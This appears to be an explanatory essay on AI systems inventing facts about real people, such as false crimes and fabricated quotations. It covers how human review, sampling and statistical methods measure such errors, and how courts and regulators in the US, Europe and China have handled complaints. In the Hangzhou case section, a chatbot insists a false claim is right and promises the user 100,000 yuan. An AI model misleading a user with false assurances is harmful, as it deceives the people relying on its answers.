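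An earlier automatic check might make reviewers even more trusting. An editor who knows that a program has already compared a profile with the record may only skim the profile. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* warns that clinicians tend to give AI output too little scrutiny and do worse under real working conditions, but it cites this as a known problem and doesn't test it. None of the studies here gave reviewers the same text with and without a label saying it had passed a check, so the size of this effect for biographies is unknown.

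An employer could measure how much its reviewers catch by planting errors in some of the profiles they read. Cecil and Freedman did something similar by writing some of their prompts so that the chatbot would make a factual error. In 35 sections where they expected such an error, neither the reviewers nor GPT-5 reported one.

### Notes about clients and patients

Social workers in Britain increasingly use AI tools that transcribe their meetings and write summaries for the client's file. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, published a study of these tools in February 2026. According to Local Government Lawyer, its researchers interviewed 39 social workers from 17 local authorities. CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 85 authorities use the tools in social care.

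Many of the social workers liked the tools because they saved time. But *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (Information for Practice, 2026) reports that the study warned of a "great risk" of inaccurate information entering care records. CARE mentions false warnings of suicidal ideation in official records, an especially serious kind of invented attribute.

Review is supposed to catch these errors, and social workers accept full responsibility for what the tools write. However, according to a passage quoted in the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*, they hold very different views of how accurate the tools are and what a "human in the loop" means. The Institute's Imogen Parker also stresses that poor review could have serious consequences. In *Scribe and prejudice?*, Parker (2026) argues that the tools could give social workers much more time with the people in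 their care, but need robust regulation, testing and guidance. Although interviews can show that practices differ, they can't measure what share of errors gets through.

The social worker who attended the meeting is in the best position to correct the note. A colleague who opens the file a year later has only the text, and will probably treat a false warning about suicide as a fact. An error can also affect whether someone gets welfare, since social-work records help decide this. Joung, Nam and colleagues make this point about South Korea in *Making Visible, Making Invisible*. They had four social workers there try an AI note-taker for two weeks. The participants said it picked up information they had missed during interviews, so notes written without AI aren't a perfect standard of comparison.

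Doctors who use similar tools vary just as much in how they review the output. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 141 British GPs who use AI to write their notes, 44% said they find errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. While 41% said they correct nearly all of it, 16% said they correct a tenth or less. We can't tell whether the doctors who correct little have better software or read less carefully, because doctors can report only the errors they notice. More than a third reported more errors when several patients or carers were present, where the software can presumably more easily attach one person's details to another.

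The best result for human review comes from speech recognition. *For the record*, a review of research on AI notes in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in such notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI draft, similar to the four minutes that SynthBio's reviewers spent on a biography. But someone who dictated a note knows what they said, and a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence, whereas an invented degree usually does make sense. The review adds that omissions are especially hard to spot.

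### A fact-checker and invented quotations

The filmmaker Steven Rosenbaum used ChatGPT and Claude while working on *The Future of Truth: How AI Reshapes Reality*, published in May 2026. He said he marked the claims that came from AI and sent them to a fact-checker affiliated with the publisher. Five days after publication, The New York Times asked him about several suspicious quotations, and he confirmed that AI had produced them.

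A false quotation attributes words, and often an opinion, to a real person. The journalist Kara Swisher objected to how her false quotation made her sound, and the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett said that hers misrepresented her views on emotion. A quotation from Meredith Broussard was real but came from an interview, not the book Rosenbaum cited. One from Lee McIntyre contained several invented words, but he said it didn't misrepresent him.

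Rosenbaum said that the fact-checking had worked "incredibly effectively, but not a hundred percent". It is unclear whether the false quotations were among the claims he had marked. If they weren't, the fact-checker may have had no reason to check them. If they were, the likely explanation, suggested by the journalist Kyle Orland, is that fact-checkers are used to assuming that an author has copied quotations word for word. Either way, catching the false quotations required tracing each one to its source. Wired said that it had verified every quotation in the excerpt it printed.

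### Which texts should a person read?

A firm with thousands of profiles may not have time to review them all. It can instead have people read only the profiles that an automatic check flags, or a random sample. The two methods serve different purposes. Suppose, for example, that 50 of 1,000 profiles contain an unsupported claim, and that an automatic check flags 150 profiles, including 40 of those 50. A reviewer takes four minutes per profile and catches 80% of the faulty ones she reads.

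| What she reads | Profiles read | Hours | Faulty profiles corrected | Faulty profiles left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 | 67 | 40 | 10 |
| Flagged profiles | 150 | 10 | 32 | 18 |
| A random 100 | 100 | 7 | 4 | 46 |

Reading the flagged profiles corrects far more errors per hour than reading a random sample, but the reviewer never sees the faulty profiles that the automatic check misses. Reading a random sample corrects almost nothing, but it lets the firm estimate how many profiles are faulty. The estimate here would be about 4% instead of the true 5%, because the reviewer misses some errors in the sample too. A sensible compromise is to read all the flagged profiles and a random sample of the others.

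The table also assumes that the reviewer finds every kind of error equally well. Both the program and the reviewer may miss a plausible invention, such as a degree in civil engineering. More errors would then remain than the table suggests, even if the reviewer read every description.

Estimating the error rate requires a random sample. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, doctors used AI to help write 7,545 clinic notes and rated 356 of them for errors and potential harm. That is a reasonable number, but if doctors in such a project mostly rate the notes that seem odd to them, the estimated error rate will be too high.

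Measuring rare errors requires large samples. For *HalluPeer* (2026), two experts compared 1,161 reviews of scientific papers with the papers and found 20 hallucinations, a rate of 1.7%. Even with that sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.1% to 2.6%. At a rate of 1.7%, an auditor would have to read 175 texts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one hallucination. Invented convictions are presumably much rarer, so a firm that reads 100 profiles and finds none has learned very little about its risk.

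### Combining a few careful labels with many cheap ones

A language model can check every claim cheaply, but its error rate may be consistently too high or too low. People are slower, but a small set of their labels can correct the model's result. The method is called prediction-powered inference, and its simplest form is

estimated error rate = machine's rate on the large set + (human rate on the sample − machine's rate on the sample)

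Suppose a program checks 10,000 claims from staff profiles and flags 6% of them as unsupported. A person and the program then each check another 200 claims, chosen at random. The person finds 16 unsupported claims (8%) and the program finds 10 (5%). The program's rate is therefore about three points too low, and the corrected estimate is 6% + 3% = 9%.

If eight of the program's ten flags match the person's, this estimate's margin of error is about 3.1 percentage points. With the 200 human labels alone, the margin would be 3.8 points, and the person would have to check about 290 claims to reach 3.1. A more accurate program would save more work. If the program is inaccurate, a refined formula gives its labels less weight, so the estimate depends mostly on the human labels.

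*Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) extends this to several automatic checkers with different prices. The method calculates how many labels to buy from each checker, or combination of checkers, within a fixed budget. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote biographies of 524 computer scientists. The researchers paired each biography with facts already collected about the person and estimated the share of consistent pairs.

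The cheap checkers were groups of copies of a smaller model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Each copy assessed a pair, and another copy used these assessments to output yes, no or uncertain. An uncertain result could lead to a second round of debate. Larger groups and extra rounds were more accurate but cost more.

In 500,000 simulated trials, each with 250 trusted labels, the new method was more accurate on average than the simpler ones at every budget. Its stated margins of error were slightly too narrow at the largest budgets. With only ten trusted labels, every method's margins were much too narrow, so a firm can't replace an audit with a handful of examples.

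Each trusted label in this test was the majority verdict of five judgments by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that had written the biographies, rather than a human judgment. Cowen-Breen and colleagues justify this with an earlier study in which ChatGPT's judgments matched human labels more than 95% of the time, but that study covered only 100 examples and a different model. The arithmetic is the same with human labels, but it can only make the estimate match the labels the user trusts. If human reviewers overlook half of the errors in the sample, the estimate will be about half the true rate.

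The test also measured only agreement with known facts. Gemini wrote that the mathematician Richard Hamming joined Bell Labs in 1945, while the list of facts gives 1946, so this pair counted as inconsistent. If Gemini had also invented a prize for him, the prize would have affected the result only if it contradicted a listed fact.

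## Do warnings, filters and corrections protect the people described?

When an invented fact gets past every check, the person it describes can ask the company to correct it, complain to a regulator, or sue. Lawsuits have achieved little so far. yam News' *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦* (2026), an article from Taiwan, follows four disputes in the United States and one in Australia up to 15 November 2026, and nobody had won damages in any of them. Some courts in Germany and China have been more willing to hold companies responsible.

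### An accusation that its only reader didn't believe

The most developed American ruling concerns Mark Walters, a radio host. In 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT replied that the suit accused Walters, whom it described as the group's chief financial officer, of embezzling from the group. Walters had never held that post, and the suit contained no such accusation.

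Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, which roughly means telling others something false that damages a person's reputation. In May 2025, a Georgia court granted OpenAI summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. As Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, explains, the court gave three independent reasons, so any one of them would have been enough:

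1. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as a statement of fact.
2. Walters did not show that OpenAI was at fault.
3. He did not show that he had suffered any damage.

The first reason depended heavily on the circumstances. OpenAI had shown Riehl general warnings about errors. According to a commentary from the think tank AEI, ChatGPT had also replied that it couldn't open the link he supplied and had no information about the period when the suit was filed. The law professor Goldman points out in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that Riehl sat on the foundation's board and was familiar with hallucinations. Riehl discovered the mistake within about 90 minutes and, the ABA Journal reports, never published it. He also admitted that he had not believed the accusation, and *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a case note by the law firm Loeb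 & Loeb, treats this as one of the grounds for the result.

Benesch, another law firm, reads the ruling more broadly and attributes the result on this point to OpenAI's explicit warnings that outputs may be inaccurate. A narrower reading seems safer, because a recruiter who asks about Tove Marchbank and gets a fluent answer about a fraud conviction may have seen the same disclaimer but none of the other signs that Riehl saw.

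OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors mattered for the second reason. Walters argued, in effect, that a careful company would not release a system that invents false statements about people. The court rejected this argument because it would put OpenAI at fault for operating ChatGPT, whatever precautions it took. Walters needed evidence that OpenAI had been less careful than a reasonable company in its position, and he did not rebut the testimony of OpenAI's expert.

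In its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), OpenAI had also argued that Walters was a nationally known public figure. In American law, public figures must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. OpenAI's general knowledge that ChatGPT makes mistakes was not enough to prove this. Marchbank is a private person, so she would generally have to prove only negligence, which is easier.

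### What changes after a complaint

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has sued two AI companies. In April 2025, he sued Meta because its chatbot had generated the false claim that he took part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. They settled that August for an undisclosed amount, and Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on political bias and hallucinations. A settlement doesn't decide any legal question, so this one is weak evidence of how a court would have ruled.

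Google did not settle. Starbuck's complaint lists 22 statements that Google's AI tools produced between 14 August and 17 October 2025, including claims that several women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had abused an ex-wife (who doesn't exist), and that he had shot a man in the leg. Google does not contend that any of the statements are true. In July 2026, Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the case, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*.

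Unlike Walters, Starbuck had complained first. In December 2023 and February 2024, he posted on X about false statements by an earlier Google chatbot and tagged senior people at the company. He then sent letters on 31 July and 12 August 2025, which reached Google's legal department. All 22 statements came after those letters.

A company may know that its model makes mistakes but learn that a particular claim about a person is false only when someone complains. If the people responsible could then have stopped the claim but did nothing, a court can treat their inaction as evidence of actual malice.

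Starbuck will still have to prove this with clear and convincing evidence. Neither side gave the court the letters, so Adams did not know which claims they mentioned. This could matter a lot, because a model that invents one crime may invent a different one next time. Google could not have learned from a letter about a sexual assault claim that its model would invent a shooting, but the letter might show that Google knew its tools were making up crimes about Starbuck.

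At this stage, Adams had to accept Starbuck's allegations as true and ask only whether he could conceivably win. Starbuck alleges that 2,843,917 people received false statements about him, a number he got from Google's chatbot. Google objected that he was relying on the same system he says makes things up. Adams allowed the number because it might be right, and for the same reason she allowed an answer in which the chatbot "admitted" that Google had deliberately biased it against him. But a model can easily make up either kind of answer, so neither should carry much weight at trial without other evidence.

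Google also relied on its warnings to users. Adams declined to consider them at this stage because nothing in the record showed which warnings the readers had seen. She added that Delaware law doesn't require proof that a reader believed the statement, so Starbuck may not face the problem Walters had when Riehl didn't believe what he read.

Starbuck could still lose despite the ruling. Walters noted in a brief to the Gwinnett County Superior Court (2025) that his case had also survived motions to dismiss in federal and state court, but he lost four months later. Starbuck's case was still pending in mid-November 2026, as was a suit against Google by Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company. Wolf River claimed $24.7 million in damages after a Google summary falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company. A federal court sent that case back to state court in January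 2026 without considering whether the summary was defamatory.

The cost of suing can also end a dispute. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, planned to sue after ChatGPT wrongly described him as one of the guilty parties in a bribery case, but he dropped the plan mainly because of the expense.

### The European duty of accuracy

People can also complain under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 5(1)(d) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Unlike Walters, someone who complains under this article doesn't have to show that the false statement damaged their reputation.

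noyb, a privacy organisation based in Vienna, has filed two complaints against OpenAI about false statements. The first, in April 2024, concerned a public figure's date of birth. Max Schrems confirmed that he was the public figure, according to Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024). By noyb's account, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could only block it in answers to certain prompts.

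The second complaint concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen from Trondheim, Norway. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third, and received a 21-year prison sentence. Nobody has ever accused Holmen of a crime. But the answer got his home town and number of sons right, which might have made the rest easier to believe for someone who knew him slightly. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) asks Norway's regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model so that it produces accurate results about him, and also suggests a fine.

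noyb still listed the complaint as pending in late November 2026, 20 months after filing it. By the end of June 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission had become the lead regulator for the case. noyb had tried to avoid this by arguing that OpenAI makes the relevant decisions in the United States and that its Irish office mostly does sales.

Italy's regulator went further than any other in Europe, fining OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. According to Chiara (2025), the accuracy rule was among the provisions the regulator found OpenAI had broken. A court in Rome annulled the decision in March 2026. The court ruled only on jurisdiction and did not examine OpenAI's nine other grounds of appeal, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. We therefore don't know whether the accuracy finding would have survived.

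The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the Italian decision as the only final one in Europe about ChatGPT's launch period. It also credits regulators with some practical successes. For example, within weeks of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI added a privacy notice and let people opt out of having their data used for training.

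### Blocking an answer and correcting a model

noyb argues that OpenAI can't comply with the GDPR by hiding a false statement from users, because the law also covers data that a company processes internally. For a database, the remedy is simple. If Marchbank's employer has the wrong start year for her, it can change one field. A language model has no field for her start year, and the same numbers inside the network that produce statements about her also produce statements about everyone else.

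ChatGPT's training data probably contained no report that Holmen had killed his sons. The model more likely combined his name and town with patterns from news stories about other crimes. If so, OpenAI has no false record to find and delete, but the model could still write the same story again.

Suppose that a model sometimes writes that Marchbank has a conviction for fraud. Its developer could respond in several ways:

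| Measure | What it changes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Block her name | The program stops any answer that names her | It also stops true statements, and answers about her namesakes |
| Filter out the claim | The program removes the claim when it recognizes it | The model rewords the claim or invents another crime |
| Search the web first | The model has more information when it answers | The search finds her namesake, or a customer uses the model without search |
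| Remove her data from future training | Later models learn less about her | The current model stays the same, and later ones can still guess |
| Fine-tune on correct facts | The current model gives the false claim a lower probability | The claim returns with a different prompt, or the model gets worse at other facts |

The first two measures block the claim without changing the model. Web search doesn't change the model either, but it seems to have worked for Holmen. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT stopped calling him a murderer once it began to search for information about people. noyb still objects that incorrect data may remain in the model and that Holmen has no way to check.

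Removing someone from the training data is difficult. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) concerns a person who complained to the Dutch regulator after asking OpenAI which of their data it had used. OpenAI replied that its training data is not indexed by person. It could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but this would not find every mention of the person. OpenAI did not find the person's email address, and it offered to filter their verified data out of future training.

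That may be a reasonable answer to someone who objects to the use of their data, but it would do little to prevent invented attributes. A filter for Marchbank's email address would miss a sentence that gives only her name. If a better filter removed every true sentence about her, a later model would have less information about her and might guess more.

People can also ask OpenAI to remove their personal data from ChatGPT's answers. yam News notes that OpenAI reviews these requests case by case and may refuse. Even if it agrees, a false claim may remain on other websites and in search engines.

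### When an AI summary counts as the company's own words

A German court was much stricter about warnings and links than the court in Georgia. Two related publishers in Munich complained that Google's AI Overview, a summary shown with search results, associated them with fraud and subscription traps. The summary had drawn on a warning about a different company (UTS, 2026), so the error resembles the biographies that merge people with the same name.

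In LG München I (2026), the Munich Regional Court prohibited Google from repeating most of the disputed statements, with a penalty of up to €250,000 for each breach. It rejected Google's defence that a search engine is responsible for other people's content only if it fails to act after learning of an obvious violation. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the court held Google directly liable because the AI Overview is new content, not a list of sources. The court also dismissed the argument that readers can check the sources themselves.

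According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the court pointed out that Google could compare an overview with its sources without contacting the people who wrote them. Entailment software makes this kind of comparison, but here it would also have had to recognise that the source was about another company.

The publishers had complained by letter and email on 2 February 2026. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form. The publishers say a search on 10 February still produced a similar text. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company, so Google's system could evidently produce a correct summary.

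This was a preliminary injunction, not an award of damages, and Google has said it will appeal, according to Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination* (2026). The injunction protected companies, not individuals. An individual would probably be in a stronger position, since the court found the GDPR inapplicable only because the publishers aren't natural persons.

### Fault in Chinese courts

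The Hangzhou Internet Court reached a result closer to the American one. A chatbot gave a student false information about a university campus, insisted it was right, and promised 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The student sued for the money and lost. According to Cai's *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*, the court found that the chatbot's promise did not bind its provider, which was liable only if it was at fault. The provider had warned users and taken precautions against hallucinations, and the student had not shown any harm. Liang writes in *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* that neither side appealed, so the judgment is final.

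According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), the precautions were common in the industry. This standard protects people only as well as common industry practice does. The case also did not involve a false statement about a person, so it is weak evidence of how the court would treat such a statement.

Chinese providers have lost in court when the false statement was about a person. A court ordered an apology after Baidu's AI falsely stated that a lawyer had received a prison sentence, according to the OECD's *Chinese Courts Rule Against AI Platforms for Defamation and Copyright Infringement* (2026), whose summary is AI-generated. MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026) reports that the appeal court held the provider liable but did not impose strict liability, which would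 make a provider liable for errors however careful it had been. The two reports may describe the same dispute.

Whoever publishes the text can also be responsible. A Beijing court held that people who publish AI-generated text must verify it themselves, according to MLex's *Beijing court rejects AI defense in defamation case*. By that reasoning, if Marchbank's employer put a false profile on its website, it could not blame the model.

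### Who should pay for an invented crime?

The best argument for holding AI companies liable is that the person described has so little control. A warning that ChatGPT makes mistakes is meant for its users. Marchbank may not be one of them, and the warning doesn't help her if a reader ignores it. Holmen's greatest fear is that someone could read the story and believe it, because some people assume there must be some truth behind an accusation. The company, however, decides when its model should decline to answer, whether the model searches the web, and how to handle complaints. Walters also argued that a jury should decide whether OpenAI had been careful enough, and that someone falsely accused of a crime shouldn't have to prove a specific financial loss.

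The best argument against liability is that no company can offer a general-purpose model that answers questions about people without ever making a mistake. If companies had to pay for every false statement, they might refuse to discuss private individuals at all or block many more names, which would also suppress accurate answers. Some users also provoke false statements on purpose. When Starbuck sued, Google said that a sufficiently creative user can get a chatbot to say something misleading, as quoted in PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. A false answer that one sceptical journalist reads and discards also does far less harm than a false newspaper article.

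These objections are strongest against strict liability, and much weaker when a company's system keeps repeating a specific accusation after someone has shown the company that it is false. Requiring companies to act on such complaints would not penalize them for honest mistakes, though they would need a way to tell genuine complaints from attempts to suppress true information.

But a duty that begins only when someone complains protects only people who find out about the false statement. Holmen found out because he asked ChatGPT about himself. If a recruiter reads that Marchbank was convicted of fraud and rejects her application, she may never learn the reason.
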